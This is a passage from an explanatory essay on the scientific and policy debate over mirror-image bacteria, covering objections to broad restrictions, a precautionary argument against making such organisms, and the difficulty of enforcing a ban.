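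The biochemist Ting Zhu, who builds mirror-image molecules at Westlake University in China, objected in *Nature* in 2025 that mirror organisms were still a distant prospect and that broad restrictions could block useful research. The original group had tried to avoid this by exempting research on the molecules, since some may make good medicines. The dispute is therefore mostly about which research to restrict. The synthetic biologist John Glass told *Nature* that nearly everyone considers mirror life "a very, very bad idea" (Ireland 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*).

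Mirror bacteria fit Taleb's rule better than any crop or mosquito does. They could multiply without help, evolved defences have never been tested against them, and biologists have described the steps by which they could cause global harm. The chance of each step is unknown, but people would give up little by not making the bacteria. A gene drive against malaria differs most on this last point, because the disease kills hundreds of thousands of people each year.

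Scientists met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss limits on mirror life, and some were still pressing for a ban or heavy restrictions in June 2026 (Cara, 2026, *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*). Ireland writes that prevention is proving harder than it sounds. A voluntary promise binds only the laboratories that make it, and a single laboratory that ignored it could be enough to defeat it. In November 2026, *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reported progress towards detecting mirror life. Detection would help to enforce a ban, but it might come too late to contain bacteria that had already spread.
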